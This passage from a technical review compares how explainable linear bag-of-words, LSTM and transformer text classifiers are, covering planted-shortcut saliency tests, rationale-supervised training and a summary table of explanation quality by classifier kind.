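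The choice of explanation method alone can determine which classifier appears easier to explain. In the planted-token tests by Bastings and colleagues, the gradient's L2 norm did better on BERT and gradient times input did better on the LSTM, although the two classifiers were equally accurate on the shortcut. Researchers using only one of these methods would have concluded that one architecture was much easier to explain than the other.

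To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train all the classifiers on the same texts with equivalent pre-training and compare versions of equal accuracy. They would also need several explanation methods, with settings suited to each classifier, and, as baselines, a random ranking and an untrained copy of each classifier. Equal accuracy might require weakening the best classifier, for example by using a smaller BERT, and the result would then apply to classifiers that few developers would choose. For practical decisions, it makes sense to compare the best available version of each kind, as long as nobody attributes the difference to architecture alone.

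### Comparisons since 2023

In more recent work, researchers have mostly stopped asking which architecture is easier to explain. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) compares explanation methods on BERT and an eight-layer LSTM, chosen as examples of popular classifiers. *DeepFaith* (2025) also compares explanation methods on LSTMs and transformers, using film reviews and news topics. Its own method beat all the others on film reviews for both kinds of classifier and matched the best of them on news. A good method can therefore do well on both architectures, but these results do not show which architecture is easier to explain.

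Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, come closer to separating training from architecture. They trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values and two small versions of BERT to base their decisions on words that people had marked. The extra training loss for one text is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{g(r)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{g(s_j)}}$$

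where $g$ is the logit of the correct label, $r$ contains only the marked words, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are $r$ and $m-1$ random selections of words from the same text. The loss is small when the marked words alone give a much higher logit than the random ones. For example, with logits of 2 for the marked words and 0 for one random selection, it is 0.13. If both logits are 0, it is 0.69. A second weight sets how much this loss counts compared with ordinary classification errors, and Resck and colleagues tried many combinations of the two.

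The explanations became considerably more plausible and remained as faithful in removal tests, with little or no drop in performance. The training loss changes what the classifier relies on, which changes the saliency maps even though the loss does not include saliency scores. Plausibility therefore depends partly on how a classifier is trained, so BERT's advantage in human agreement is not a fixed property of transformers.

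Some classifiers don't fit into one kind. Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, use a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector, then train a logistic regression on a few dozen labelled examples. On 17 tasks with two to four labels, this did at least as well as prompting a large language model, and usually better. Buckmann and Hill describe the resulting explanations as "stable and sensible". The logistic regression is as transparent as any linear model, since the contribution of each vector entry can be calculated exactly. But the entries are not words, and tracing them back to words requires explaining the transformer that produced them.

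### Quality by kind of classifier

The best choice depends on what a user needs from an explanation. The table combines the four comparisons with the results for each kind of classifier on its own. "Linear bag-of-words" covers logistic regression, linear SVMs and fastText.

| What the user needs | Linear bag-of-words | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution of each word | yes | no, only approximate decompositions | no, although some restricted designs give exact contributions for variables or concepts |
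| Saliency scores that find a planted shortcut | not needed, since the weights show it | reliable with several methods for one token, less so for two | reliable with the gradient's L2 norm for one token or two |
| Agreement between explanation methods | highest | lower | lower, and near chance on some texts |
| Match with the words people would mark | can be poor, because exact weights expose shortcuts | usually the lowest of three networks | highest on two of three datasets, helped by accuracy and pre-training |
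| Account of the whole classifier | complete, but far too long to read | a running total with modifiers, tested mainly on reviews | none for ordinary models |
| Help in predicting or changing the output | coefficients helped people edit reviews while visible | no clear benefit from explanations of film-review sentences | common saliency maps did not help people edit reviews, but a linear imitation did |
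| Use of context, such as negation | only within n-grams | some, but it can fade with distance | usually the best, but still unreliable |
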